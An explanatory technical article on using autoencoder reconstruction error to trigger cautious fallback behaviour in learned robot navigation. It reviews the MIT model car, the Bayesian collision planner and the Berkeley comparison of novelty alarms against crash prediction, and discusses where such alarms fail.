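# Autoencoder reconstruction error as a trigger for safe fallback in robot navigation

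## How an autoencoder signals unfamiliar input

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress its input to a short list of numbers and rebuild the input from that list. Some robots use one as a safety monitor alongside the controller, a separate network that turns camera images into steering or speed commands. Engineers train the autoencoder on the same kind of images as the controller, and it rebuilds each new camera frame. A poor match between the rebuilt frame and the original suggests that the frame is unlike the training images, so the robot falls back to more cautious behaviour by slowing down, stopping or calling for a person. *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) describes such a robot, a model car at MIT.

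The reconstruction error measures how much the autoencoder's redrawn image differs from the original, and the novelty trigger is the rule that uses this error to decide when to switch to the fallback. The scheme works only if unfamiliar images produce a high error and the controller performs badly on them, and either condition can fail while the other holds.

### Why the controller gives no warning

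Training adjusts a controller's weights until its outputs are close to the correct ones on the training images, but this does not guarantee correct outputs on other images. The network still returns an output for any image it receives. A controller that outputs a steering angle may return "4 degrees left" whether the image shows a corridor, a car park or mud covering the lens, and it gives no measure of how much the image differs from the training images.

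Controllers that choose among a fixed set of actions also output a number that engineers often read as the network's confidence. It is the largest value produced by the softmax, the last step, which converts raw scores into positive values that add up to one. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this number is an unreliable measure of confidence for classifiers built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and applies a linear formula inside each. If an input is multiplied by a larger and larger factor, it eventually stays in one region, where the gap between the two highest scores grows with the factor. Softmax depends only on the gaps between scores. With two actions,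 a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring action 73%, and a gap of 10 gives it 99.995%. The theorem covers almost every starting input, under a mild condition on the weights, and it means that no check on the outputs alone can identify these inputs as unfamiliar.

Pixel values have a maximum, so a camera image cannot move outward forever, and Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not apply directly to images. The evidence for robots comes from experiments. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested models that map a camera view and a written instruction to the movements of a robot arm. These models succeed more than 90% of the time on the standard version of the test. Told to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket, a model made nearly the same grasp after the researchers had swapped the bottle for a can of alphabet soup, and again after they had removed the bottle altogether.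 *CalVLA* (2026) describes arms that keep issuing confident actions after a missed grasp, and Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026), in *RAPT*, report similar behaviour in learned controllers for humanoid robots. None of these machines is a navigating vehicle, but the behaviour has the same cause in all of them, which is that training constrains a model's output only on the training data.

With an autoencoder as a second network, the robot can compute a reconstruction error on every frame without a label, because the correct output is the input image. It cannot compute the controller's error while driving, because nobody supplies the correct steering angle. An autoencoder may also detect unfamiliar images that the controller misses, though this argument is less certain. A controller can learn to discard features that did not help it steer in training, and an image may be unusual only in those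 features. An autoencoder has to reconstruct the whole image, including details such as wallpaper, and reconstructing such details causes problems discussed later. Hein and colleagues considered adding a separate model of the training data but thought it the less promising of two remedies, because earlier work had found such models assigning high probability to images unlike the training data.

### From image to alarm

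Write an image as a list x of n pixel values. The encoder f turns it into a latent code z = f(x), a list of m numbers, with m much smaller than n. The decoder g turns the code back into an image, x̂ = g(z). The reconstruction error is usually the mean squared difference over pixels, the definition that Feeney and Hughes (2021), in *Evaluating the Use of Reconstruction Error for Novelty Localization*, also use:

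r(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Engineers train the autoencoder on familiar images only, adjusting the encoder and decoder together to reduce the average reconstruction error r. They need no labels and no examples of unfamiliar images. This is the main attraction for robotics, where nobody can photograph in advance everything a robot might encounter.

The short code, or bottleneck, prevents the network from simply copying its input. If the code were as long as the image, the network could pass every pixel through unchanged, and the error would be near zero for any image. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) warns that a network that learned this identity function could not detect anomalies. With 50 numbers to describe 10,000 pixels, the network can do well only by exploiting regularities in the training images, such as floors that meet walls along straight lines, so it should reconstruct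 an image without those regularities poorly. In the same tutorial, an autoencoder trained on 60,000 handwritten digits is given a picture of a shoe among the digits, and the shoe has the highest error, 0.062. Munn and colleagues further discourage copying by combining a moderate bottleneck with denoising, in which the network must restore the clean input from a corrupted version.

Researchers used reconstruction error to detect unfamiliar input before deep learning. In *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification*, Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck (1995) described Hippo, a system that trained a network to reconstruct examples of one class, then classified new cases by whether the network reconstructed them accurately. In the same year, Petsche, Marcantonio and colleagues (1995), in *A Neural Network Autoassociator for Induction Motor Failure Prediction*, trained a network to reconstruct spectra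 from healthy electric motors and got larger errors on spectra from a faulty motor.

The designer then has to choose how large an error counts as unfamiliar. *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang, 2021) reports that Japkowicz and colleagues set the threshold from the largest error on any training example, so one blurred picture can determine it. Richter and Roy used a high percentile instead. For example, if the errors for 10,000 familiar frames are sorted from smallest to largest, the 9,900th is the 99th-percentile threshold. Any new frame with a larger error triggers the fallback.

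A trigger set at the 99th percentile of reconstruction error on familiar images also fires on about 1% of familiar frames. With a camera that delivers 20 frames a second, it would fire on familiar input every five seconds on average, though in practice these firings cluster because neighbouring frames look alike. The threshold should be calculated from a calibration set of familiar images held out of training, because a network tends to reconstruct its training images slightly better than new ones from the same building. The percentile determines only how often the trigger fires on familiar input. This procedure doesn't measure what share of unfamiliar images the trigger catches, which depends on their reconstruction errors.

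A high reconstruction error at a pixel does not show that the unfamiliar part of the image is there. Feeney and Hughes trained an autoencoder on the digits 0 to 4, then compared the ten pixels with the largest error to the ten pixels where a change would most affect the total error. For the unfamiliar digits 5 to 9, the two sets most often shared only two pixels.

### The variational autoencoder

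Many later monitors use a variational autoencoder (VAE), in which the encoder returns a probability distribution over codes, q(z|x), instead of a single code. Training maximises

L(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)), with z drawn from q(z|x).

E[log p(x|z)] is the average log-probability that the decoder gives to the original image. If the decoder's distribution is a bell curve of fixed width around the rebuilt image, log p(x|z) equals a constant minus a multiple of the squared error, so a higher value means a more accurate reconstruction. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the distribution of codes for this image is from a fixed reference p(z), normally a standard bell curve. For one code number with mean μ and variance σ², it is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1.

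The two parts conflict. Without the divergence, the encoder could shrink every σ towards zero and scatter its codes anywhere, as in an ordinary autoencoder. If the divergence were the only part, the encoder would give every image the same distribution of codes, and the decoder could at best produce an average image.

A VAE can reconstruct one frame several times, each from a different draw of z. In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), Cai and Koutsoukos scored a set of such draws to make detection steadier than it would be with a single score. Other monitors report a negative log-likelihood (NLL), which measures how improbable the input is under the model, so a higher NLL means a less familiar input.

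### A camera with two pixels

A camera with two pixels, each reading from 0 to 10, gives a simple example of what reconstruction error measures. Every training picture is dim and uniform, with both pixels at the same value t between 0 and 1. An autoencoder with a one-number code can learn to reconstruct these pictures with zero error. Its encoder averages the two pixels, and its decoder outputs that average for both.

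When the autoencoder receives the two-pixel image (0.5, 0.9), its code is 0.7 and its reconstruction is (0.7, 0.7). Each pixel is off by 0.2, so the mean squared error is 0.04. A trigger with a threshold below 0.04 correctly fires.

If the autoencoder is then given (5, 5), the code is 5, the rebuilt picture is (5, 5), and the error is zero. The nearest training picture, (1, 1), is 5.66 away, while (0.5, 0.9) was only 0.28 from its nearest training picture. So (5, 5) gets a lower error despite being twenty times further from the data, and no threshold can correct that ranking. Reconstruction error measures distance from the surface the network has learned, which here is an endless diagonal line, and the training data fill only a short stretch of that line.

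Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove the general version for linear autoencoders. If a training point is projected onto the learned surface and then moved outward along it, the error stays at zero at any distance. They also work through the same diagonal example with ReLU units. For deeper networks, they offer experiments rather than a proof. They trained an image autoencoder on the digits 4, 5 and 7, searched its codes, and decoded one from outside the region that the training digits occupied. The resulting image resembled none of the three digits, yet its error was 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-reconstructed training image.

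This gap is striking, but Bouman and Heskes found it by deliberately searching for images that would expose it, and a camera is unlikely to capture such an image. The fault also depended on the random starting weights and the choice of digits, and it sometimes disappeared after one round of training and returned after the next. This inconsistency is also a problem, because a monitor may pass every available test and still have the fault.

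One fix is to check the code as well as the error. In the example, the training codes run from 0 to 1, so a code of 5 is clearly unfamiliar. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) adds the code's distance from the training codes to the error. The error is still needed, because the point (0.5, 0.9) has a code of 0.7, which is well within the training range. Bouman and Heskes likewise conclude that distances between codes do not always reveal an anomaly.

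### Unfamiliar is not the same as unsafe

Even if the autoencoder sorted familiar from unfamiliar images without a mistake, the robot could still switch to its fallback at the wrong times, because the controller may cope with an unfamiliar image and fail on a familiar one. There are four possible combinations of a familiar or unfamiliar image with a controller that copes or fails.

| | Controller's action is adequate | Controller's action is inadequate |
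|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | No alarm, and none needed | Missed hazard |
| **Unfamiliar input** | False alarm | Justified switch to the fallback |

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, distinguish between unfamiliar inputs and inputs that an image classifier gets wrong. False alarms make the system less available, and missed hazards make it less safe. They argue that researchers should score a monitor by the errors it catches, because "unfamiliar" has no firm boundary. In their example, doubling the brightness of small photographs lowers a classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. The brightened photographs may or may not count as unfamiliar, but if a monitor rejects all of them, four out of five rejections are false alarms. At four times the normal brightness, accuracy is 37.9% and most rejections are justified. Dario, Chenevier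 and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, apply the same distinction to networks that find the runway for a landing aircraft. They class reconstruction error among the detectors of unfamiliar data, separate from monitors aimed at the model's mistakes, and repeat that unfamiliarity is at best a rough proxy for those mistakes.

Averaging over pixels makes the proxy rougher because a small but important change can raise the error less than a harmless one. Suppose a lamp brightens a corridor and every pixel in the reconstruction is off by 0.1. The mean squared error rises by 0.01. If a child steps out and covers 1% of the image, with a squared error of 0.2 at each of those pixels, the mean rises by only 0.002, a fifth as much. Yet the lamp is a harmless change, meaning that the controller's action is still adequate, while the child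 is a control-relevant change, meaning that the action can now be wrong. Rausch and colleagues describe two nearly identical pictures of pedestrians near a zebra crossing, where the car must stop in one and may drive on in the other. This example is only an illustration, since their experiments used only digits and letters.

Inadequate output is also harder to define for a robot's controller than for a classifier. A classifier's label is right or wrong, but many steering angles will take a car safely round a bend, and a poor one may do no damage until seconds later, or none at all if the next command corrects it. Experimenters therefore have to choose a proxy for inadequate output, such as a collision or a departure from the lane, and results can depend on the choice. For any robot with this trigger, they then need to find out whether the reconstruction error rose when the controller was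 about to fail or when something harmless had changed.

*A Real-Time Novelty Detector For A Mobile Robot* (Marsland, Nehmzow and Shapiro, 2000) describes an early experiment with a wheeled robot that followed corridor walls at the University of Manchester. Every 10 cm, the robot passed readings from 16 sonar sensors to a novelty filter. The filter, which was not an autoencoder, matched each reading to the nearest of 100 stored patterns. Its response to a pattern weakened each time that pattern recurred, then slowly recovered. At first everything scored as novel. After a few runs only the doorways and cracks in the wall did, and by the sixth trial nothing did. In a second, similar corridor, the filter responded to the doorways again because the doors there sat deeper in the wall.

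In another trial, the researchers opened a door and stood a cardboard box in the gap. The infrared sensors that guided the wall-following could detect the box, but it was too low for the sonar that fed the filter. The robot could therefore follow the wall past the doorway as before, while the filter registered a new feature. This response was correct for Marsland and colleagues, who wanted a robot for inspection, but it would have been a false alarm if the filter had triggered a brake.

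## The MIT car that slowed down in unfamiliar buildings

On the MIT car, unlike on the Manchester robot, a novelty alarm changed how the vehicle drove. Richter and Roy used the alarm to decide whether the car could rely on a learned prediction of collisions or had to drive cautiously. They adapted an earlier planner that used a laser scanner instead of a camera and had no autoencoder. *Bayesian Learning for Safe High-Speed Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Richter, Vega-Brown and Roy, 2015) describes that planner in detail, and it already fell back to a safe rule in unfamiliar places.

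### A faster way round blind corners

The task in 2015 was to drive a model car to a goal in an unmapped building as quickly as possible. The car's laser scanner measures only what is in its line of sight. A conventional safe planner treats all unseen space as a possible obstacle, so it chooses only movements that let the car stop within the space already scanned. Near a blind corner that space is short, so the planner slows the car from 4 m/s to 1 m/s.

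Richter and colleagues considered this too cautious, because corridors usually continue round corners. Their planner had the car take the corner at 6 m/s, too fast to stop within the visible space.

The planner picks from a library of short movements, each two metres long, and rules out any that would hit a visible obstacle. For each remaining movement a, it adds up three costs and chooses the movement with the lowest total:

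cost(a) = Jₐ(a) + h(a) + J_c · f_c(a)

Jₐ(a) is the time the movement takes. The second term, h(a), is an estimate of the remaining time to the goal, based on a shortest-path search that treats unseen space as open. J_c is a fixed penalty for a collision, and f_c(a) is the predicted probability that the movement will leave the car in a position where it can no longer avoid a collision. The car starts the chosen movement, and the planner repeats the calculation as new scans arrive.

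Richter and colleagues derived this rule from the partially observable Markov decision process, a general theory of decisions under incomplete information. An exact solution would need the probability of every map the building could have, and nobody knows those probabilities. Treating all maps as equally likely doesn't help, because most look nothing like a building. The researchers therefore learned f_c, a single number for each movement, directly from examples. Richter, Ware and Roy's earlier paper, *High-speed autonomous navigation of unknown environments using learned probabilities of collision*, introduced learned collision probabilities, and the 2015 planner added the safe rule for unfamiliar places.

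Four hand-made features describe each candidate movement:

- the distance to the nearest visible obstacle along the movement
- the average clear distance in a 60-degree cone ahead
- the length of the straight free path ahead
- the speed at the end of the movement

The training examples came from a simulator. It placed the car at a random point in a known map, simulated a laser scan from there and picked a movement that looked clear in the scan. A second planner, which had the whole map, then searched for a way to continue another three movements, or 6 m, without hitting anything. If the search failed, the example counted as a collision.

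### How the safe rule takes over

To predict the risk of a new movement, the planner averages the outcomes of training examples with similar features, giving more weight to the most similar ones. It also mixes in a few imaginary examples, called the prior, that express the conventional stopping rule:

f_c = (α + Σᵢ kᵢyᵢ) / (α + β + Σᵢ kᵢ)

Here yᵢ is 1 if training example i ended in a collision and 0 otherwise. The weight kᵢ measures how similar example i is to the new movement and falls to zero when the two are very different. The prior adds α imaginary collisions and β imaginary safe outcomes, with α + β = 5. The value of α is zero if the car could still stop within the free space it sees, and positive otherwise.

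The sum of the weights is the effective number of similar examples, and it measures how familiar the situation is. With 50,000 training examples, this sum was typically 100 or more in places that resembled the training map and far below 1 in fundamentally different places, such as a forest when all the planner's examples came from buildings.

Suppose a collision carries a 20-second penalty, and the car can reach the goal in 2 seconds by taking a corner fast or in 4 seconds by taking it slowly. The fast turn breaks the stopping rule, so the prior adds four imaginary collisions and one imaginary safe outcome to its record. The slow turn obeys the rule and has a predicted risk of zero. In a familiar corridor with 100 effective examples, two of them collisions, the predicted risk of the fast turn is (4 + 2)/(5 + 100), or about 6%. Its expected total is 2 + 20 × 0.057 = 3.1 seconds, so the planner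 chooses it. With no similar examples, the risk is 4/5, the total rises to 18 seconds, and the planner chooses the slow turn. The prior gains influence gradually as similar examples become scarce, so the planner has no alarm or threshold.

Richter and colleagues ran 1,600 simulations in 25 randomly generated corridor maps. With a very low collision penalty, the car crashed every time. Once the penalty was high enough for the car to reach the goal in every run, it drove about 80% faster than the conventional safe planner and overstepped the stopping rule by 5.75 m on average. The training examples came from another map of the same kind, so the 80% figure applies to familiar surroundings. The prior contributed almost nothing there, and a planner without it was just as fast.

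In 25 trials on maps that joined corridors to stretches of forest, a planner with examples only from corridors got the car to the goal every time with the prior and only 12% of the time without it. Without the prior or any similar examples, the formula gave every movement a collision risk of 50%. This added the same penalty to every option and left their ranking unchanged, so the planner chose the fastest, and the car accelerated into the trees.

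On the real car, the planner still used examples from simulated corridors. In one run through a cluttered laboratory, it reached the goal in 11.5 seconds, compared with 23.7 seconds for the safe planner. In another run, through MIT's Stata Center, the effective number of examples was about 100 in the corridors and fell to zero in the open areas between them, where the planner relied only on its prior. The planner therefore had to adjust within seconds as the car moved between familiar and unfamiliar parts of the same building.

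The method depends on Richter and colleagues' assumption that places with different collision risks also differ in the four features. But two corridors can share all four values, even though one may continue round the corner while the other ends in a hairpin bend. The planner would then treat the wrong examples as similar and not slow down. The researchers named the difficulty of designing such features by hand as one of the main limitations, and planned to have a computer learn them instead.

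### From laser features to camera images

The 2017 car used a neural network to predict collisions from the raw camera image instead of the four features. Richter explains in the doctoral thesis *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning* (2017) that the reason for this change was that an image contains useful information from well beyond the range at which a robot can reliably measure the shape of its surroundings.

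This change removed the built-in measure of familiarity. The planner could count similar examples when each had only four features, but a simple count means little for images with thousands of pixels, because two images of the same corridor can differ at almost every pixel if the car has moved half a metre. The collision network could not replace this measure, because a standard network does not estimate its own variance. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017) notes this limitation in another network that predicts collisions.

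One remedy is to make several predictions from the same image and treat disagreement among them as a warning. Engineers can train several networks (an ensemble), train each on a different random sample of the data (the bootstrap), or switch off random parts of one network each time it runs (dropout). Richter and Roy doubted that these methods could efficiently give accurate estimates of uncertainty for images very unlike the training data. Networks trained in the same corridors may all make the same wrong prediction in a car park.

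*Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (Chen, Yoon and Shao, 2019) describes how the MIT car used an autoencoder to detect unfamiliar images. The car learned to drive through a hallway with the collision network, and a single autoencoder was trained on the same images. The car relied on the collision network while the reconstruction error stayed below the 99th percentile of the training errors, and reverted to its prior behaviour when the error rose above it. Chen and colleagues add that the exact threshold matters little when familiar and unfamiliar images look very different, because their errors form two separate groups.

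In familiar types of environment, the car travelled 50% faster than a safe baseline. In novel environments, it reverted to the prior behaviour. The earlier 80% figure came from simulated corridors, so the drop to 50% does not mean that cameras made the planner worse.

The two designs can fail in different ways. The 2015 design used the same features to predict collisions and to measure familiarity, so anything the features left out affected neither. The 2017 autoencoder responded to everything in view, including posters that had no bearing on collisions. The 2017 design also switched abruptly, leaving the collision network in full control for an image just below the threshold, whereas the 2015 formula would already have given the prior some weight.

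### How a new building becomes familiar

The fallback also let the car learn. According to Richter, engineers can deploy the system with no training, and it improves with experience. At first every place is unfamiliar, so the car drives cautiously everywhere and records what its camera sees. Those recordings become training data, and the car can drive fast in more and more places.

The autoencoder needs no labels, but the collision network has to learn which movements lead to a crash. Richter used self-supervised labelling, in which a program works out the labels from the robot's own data, so nobody has to mark images by hand. This could work much as it did in the 2015 simulator, which could label an example because it had the whole map, including the part the car could not yet see. A real car gets much of the same information by driving on. Once it has rounded a corner, its sensors have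 measured the space that was hidden a few seconds earlier. A program can then return to the earlier image, take a movement that was possible at that moment and search the completed map for a safe way to continue.

Labels computed by searching the finished map suit a cautious car because they can also cover actions the car did not attempt, such as a 6 m/s turn. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* instead uses labels that record whether the robot actually collided within a fixed number of time steps. A car that drives slowly enough to stop in time hardly ever collides, so nearly all its labels would be "no collision", and none would concern fast driving.

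Once both networks have trained on the new recordings, the autoencoder reconstructs the building well, the alarm stops firing, and the car speeds up. This could happen too early if the autoencoder learns what the building looks like from a few slow laps while the collision network still has too few examples of the building's dangerous corners. The percentile threshold doesn't prevent this, because it depends only on reconstruction errors. An engineer would have to test the collision predictions on held-out recordings from the building before letting the car drive fast there.

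### What the fallback guarantees and what the detector has to catch

Richter and Roy wrote that they could deploy the system in arbitrary environments "without concern for whether it has received the appropriate training". This would follow if the fallback were safe everywhere and the alarm fired whenever the collision network was wrong.

If the alarm fired on every frame, the car would always use its fallback, so it would be as safe as the fallback but no faster. If the alarm never fired, the car would depend entirely on the collision network. During an alarm, the car's safety depends on the fallback, and a better autoencoder cannot make up for a bad fallback. If the fallback is safe, a false alarm only slows the car down. Some robots have no such fallback; a drone that can no longer rely on its controller cannot stop in midair unless something else keeps it stable.

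The 2015 stopping rule is a good fallback because it does not depend on training data. It needs only the car's speed, its braking ability and the free space in front of it, so it applies in a forest as well as in an office. However, Richter and colleagues assumed that nothing moves except the car, that the laser has no noise, and that the car's position is known exactly. A person stepping out of a doorway violates the first assumption. A flat laser scan can also pass under a table top and show the space as free. In either case, the car could crash even though the alarm was correct.

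The claim also requires the detector to catch every place where the collision network fails. A forest is easy to tell from a corridor, but a corridor with the usual walls and floor that ends in stairs going down would be harder to detect. The stairs might barely raise the error, like the child who covers 1% of the image, and the car would then approach at full speed. Driving fast in familiar types of environment and slowly in novel ones does not test this case, which requires a scene that looks familiar but is dangerous.

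According to Chen and colleagues, Richter and Roy cautioned that their surroundings were highly structured and unlike real roads, and that pixel error would not work well with more varied training images. This is hard to reconcile with deployment in arbitrary environments. It also creates a problem for retraining, since every new building makes the training images more varied. An autoencoder that can reconstruct images of twenty buildings may also reconstruct those of a twenty-first, whether or not the collision network can handle that building.

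### Unseen digits and night-time roads

Richter and Roy also tested their detector on a simpler task, in which an autoencoder trained on handwritten digits had to flag letters as unfamiliar. Rausch and colleagues repeated this test in 2021 with 30,000 training digits and an autoencoder whose three hidden layers had 50 units each. With the threshold at the 99th percentile, the detector accepted all 100 test digits and flagged all 100 letters, as in the original test.

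They then made the task harder by removing the digits 2, 3 and 5 from the training set and treating them as unfamiliar. The autoencoder missed 83% of them. It had learned to redraw pen strokes, and the strokes of a 5 are much like those of a 6 or a 9. The corridor with the stairs poses the same problem, because the new input is made of familiar parts but means something different.

An ordinary digit classifier had the opposite weakness. When it was set to flag an image as unfamiliar if its confidence was below 99%, it flagged 86 of the 100 unseen digits but only 31 of the 100 letters.

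Rausch and colleagues improved the autoencoder in two steps. They first limited its code to between log₂ n and n numbers, where n is the number of known classes. For seven known digits, that means three to seven numbers instead of the original 50. A code of seven numbers, with wider layers on either side, cut the share of missed digits from 83% to 8%, probably because it has room for the variations within the known digits but little room for strokes in general.

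In the second step, they replaced the pixel comparison with a "fully semantic" detector, which runs the classifier on both the original image and the reconstruction and raises an alarm if the two results differ. If the autoencoder turns a 5 into something like a 6, the pixel error may be small, but the classifier's output changes. This detector flagged all 100 unseen digits and all the letters, but false alarms on familiar digits rose from 8% to 20%.

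Rausch and colleagues consider false alarms less serious than misses, which is reasonable up to a point for a car with a safe fallback. If false alarms kept the MIT car in its fallback for a fifth of a familiar route, its advantage over the safe baseline would shrink from 50% to about 36%, assuming switching took no time. The same rate of false alarms would be unworkable for a robot that stops and calls a person at each alarm.

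The perfect score came from only 100 images, so the true miss rate could still be around 3%. The researchers found the best layer sizes by experiment on this one task, and they say that their rules need more validation and that the results do not yet generalise to real traffic. A steering angle has no classes, so to apply the method to steering, an engineer would have to choose how large a change in angle counts as a different answer.

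In *Scene Novelty Prediction from Unsupervised Discriminative Feature Learning*, Ranjbar, Yeh and colleagues (2020) tested reconstruction error on pictures of real roads. They trained a convolutional autoencoder on 11,000 pictures taken from cars in American cities on clear days, then compared its errors on pictures from other clear days, in cloud, rain, fog or snow, and at night. The errors overlapped heavily, and even between day and night the gap was marginal, although a person can tell the two apart at a glance. The autoencoder's design came from a different paper, so the result is evidence about reconstruction error on varied images and does not directly measure the MIT car's network. It agrees with Richter and Roy's earlier warning, which Ranjbar and colleagues cite to explain it.

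Their own method trained a network to tell each training picture apart from all the others, without reconstructing any of them. This training led the network to give similar pictures similar lists of 256 numbers. The novelty score was the distance of a new picture's list from the centre of the training lists, adjusted for how widely those lists spread in each direction. Clear-day pictures from Karlsruhe, Germany, scored as fairly familiar, bad-weather pictures as less familiar, and night pictures as the least familiar.

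Ranjbar and colleagues also checked whether this distance was related to failure. They trained SegNet, a network that assigns each pixel to a category such as road or car, on 729 clear-day pictures, then tested it on 100 other clear-day pictures and 115 taken at night. The night pictures tended to have both a larger distance and a larger segmentation error. The scatter was wide, possibly because some night streets are well lit, so a trigger based on this distance would slow a car on some streets where SegNet still works.

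Segmentation error is more relevant to driving than the time of day, but mislabelling a patch of sky does not cause an accident. A group at Berkeley compared a similar trigger with crashes.

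## The Berkeley test of novelty alarms against crashes

In *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018) measured how many crashes a model car would avoid if it called for help whenever a VAE flagged the camera image as unfamiliar. They compared this trigger with networks that predicted collisions and with their own method, which used the VAE differently. The researchers, from Berkeley and Uber, presented the paper at the robotics conference ICRA in 2019.

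The Berkeley researchers suspected that a trigger based only on unfamiliarity would be too cautious. A robot trained in buildings with white ceilings may drive just as well under black ones, but a detector of unfamiliar images would raise the alarm as soon as the robot entered such a building. They cited the trigger on Richter and Roy's car as an earlier example.

### Three tests on recorded drives

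The collision networks received a colour image, 64 pixels wide and 36 high, and a planned sequence of 16 steering commands. They predicted whether the car would crash in each of the next 16 time steps. They needed the commands because the same view can be safe or dangerous depending on where the car steers.

Two of the three tests used a simulated car. In the texture test, the car gathered training data in three environments, and the researchers then tested it in a fourth with the same layout but different wall and floor textures. The change was designed to be harmless, since the new textures did not affect which movements led to a crash. The test data consisted of 30,000 short motions of 16 commands each.

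In the cone test, the researchers added orange and white traffic cones, which had not appeared in training. A cone is a control-relevant change because the car can hit it.

The last test used recordings from a real remote-controlled car. The training set held 53,018 motions from one building, and the test set held 29,138 from another, where the hallways had different widths and the floors, walls and ceilings looked different. The test therefore mixed harmless changes with changes that mattered for control, as moving to a new site would for most robots.

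The researchers scored the methods on recorded data, so no car stopped or called for help. They assumed that a call for help always prevents the crash. A real operator needs time to react, so the share of crashes avoided in practice would probably be lower for every method.

### When the car calls for help

A collision network gives a mean predicted time to collision, μ. Some networks also give a standard deviation, σ, which measures how much repeated predictions disagree. The car calls for help when

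μ − β·σ < 2 seconds

The number β sets the degree of caution. Suppose the mean prediction is 3.5 seconds and β is 2. If σ is 0.5 seconds, the left side is 2.5 and the car drives on. If σ is 1 second, the left side falls to 1.5 and the car calls for help, although the mean has not changed.

McAllister and colleagues estimated σ in three separate ways: with a bootstrap ensemble, with concrete dropout, and with Bayes by Backprop, which learns a probability distribution for each weight and samples weights from it. With each method, they calculated μ and σ from 100 sampled predictions. They also included an ordinary deterministic network, which has no σ, and subtracted a fixed safety margin from its prediction instead.

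The novelty trigger called for help whenever the VAE's negative log-likelihood (NLL) for the image rose above a threshold, regardless of the predicted time to collision.

Lowering the NLL threshold or raising β makes the car call for help more often, which averts more crashes but reduces the time it drives alone. The researchers therefore varied the setting for each method and compared the share of crashes averted at the same level of autonomy. Under this scoring, a method gets credit for recognising a new building only if doing so prevents crashes. *EqC* (2026) applies the same principle to robot manipulation, labelling each run by whether the robot completed the task.

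### Fewer crashes averted than by chance

In the texture test, the NLL trigger did much worse than every other method. The table gives the percentage of crashes averted at each level of autonomy for the real car in the second building. "With VAE" means that the collision network received images redrawn by the VAE, as explained below. The first row is a calculation added for comparison, and the others are McAllister and colleagues' results.

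| Method | 50% autonomy | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls at random (approximate) | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| NLL trigger | 23.6 | 18.2 | 13.3 | 8.8 | 7.6 |
| Deterministic network | 85.3 | 80.0 | 73.9 | 64.9 | 50.7 |
| Deterministic network and NLL | 81.3 | 73.3 | 62.0 | 35.5 | 7.6 |
| Deterministic network with VAE | 87.5 | 81.8 | 76.1 | 66.8 | 50.8 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 83.2 | 79.9 | 76.5 | 69.1 | 56.3 |
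| Bayes by Backprop with VAE | 89.1 | 85.3 | 79.5 | 70.9 | 56.1 |
| Concrete dropout | 82.0 | 78.5 | 74.9 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| Concrete dropout with VAE | 88.9 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 70.9 | 56.6 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 89.6 | 86.2 | 81.7 | 75.3 | 65.2 |
| Bootstrap ensemble with VAE | 91.4 | 87.8 | 83.0 | 76.6 | 64.0 |

At 50% autonomy, the NLL trigger averted 23.6% of crashes and the bootstrap ensemble 89.6%. At 90%, the figures were 7.6% and 65.2%.

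A car that ignored its camera and called for help at random half the time would avert about half of its crashes, and the NLL trigger averted fewer than half that number. This comparison is approximate because one decision to stop affects several time steps. McAllister and colleagues give the same reason for saying that their curves are not true ROC curves (the standard plot of correct alarms against false ones). The trigger was below the random figure at all five levels. The difference is too small to mean much where the trigger averted 7.6% of crashes against 10% for random calls, but it is harder to dismiss at 23.6% against 50%.

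A result so far below chance means that the score carried some information about crashes, but in the wrong direction. If the half of the images with the highest NLL preceded 23.6% of the crashes, the other half preceded 76.4%, so the car would have done better by calling for help when the scene looked familiar.

The researchers also tested whether NLL could improve a collision network by combining the deterministic network's stopping rule with the NLL rule and trying all pairs of thresholds. They seem to have chosen the best pairs on data from outside the test building, because with data from that building they could have matched the deterministic network by setting the NLL threshold too high to trigger. In the test building, the combination did worse than the network alone at every level of autonomy. At 90% autonomy it averted 7.6% of crashes, the same as the NLL trigger alone, compared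 with 50.7% for the network. The NLL rule probably used up nearly all the permitted calls because many images in that building exceeded its threshold.

### Why the score pointed the wrong way

The NLL trigger did poorly partly because it was computed from the image alone, without the steering commands. If the car faces a wall on its left, the NLL is the same whether the car steers left or right, while the collision network's output can differ. This would limit how far any image-only score could rise above chance, but it would not make a score fall below chance.

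The result matters for the MIT car only if NLL behaves like mean squared error, the score that the MIT autoencoder used, according to Chen and colleagues. With a decoder of fixed width, the reconstruction part of the NLL ranks images in the same order as squared error. Rybkin, Daniilidis and Levine (2020), in *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders*, also consider decoders that learn a separate width for each pixel. The two rankings then no longer match, because errors at some pixels count more than at others. A VAE's estimate of the NLL for the whole image also usually includes the KL divergence, which depends on how unusual the code is. McAllister and colleagues treat reconstruction accuracy as an approximation to likelihood, so their result is good evidence about this family of scores, though they did not run the MIT detector itself.

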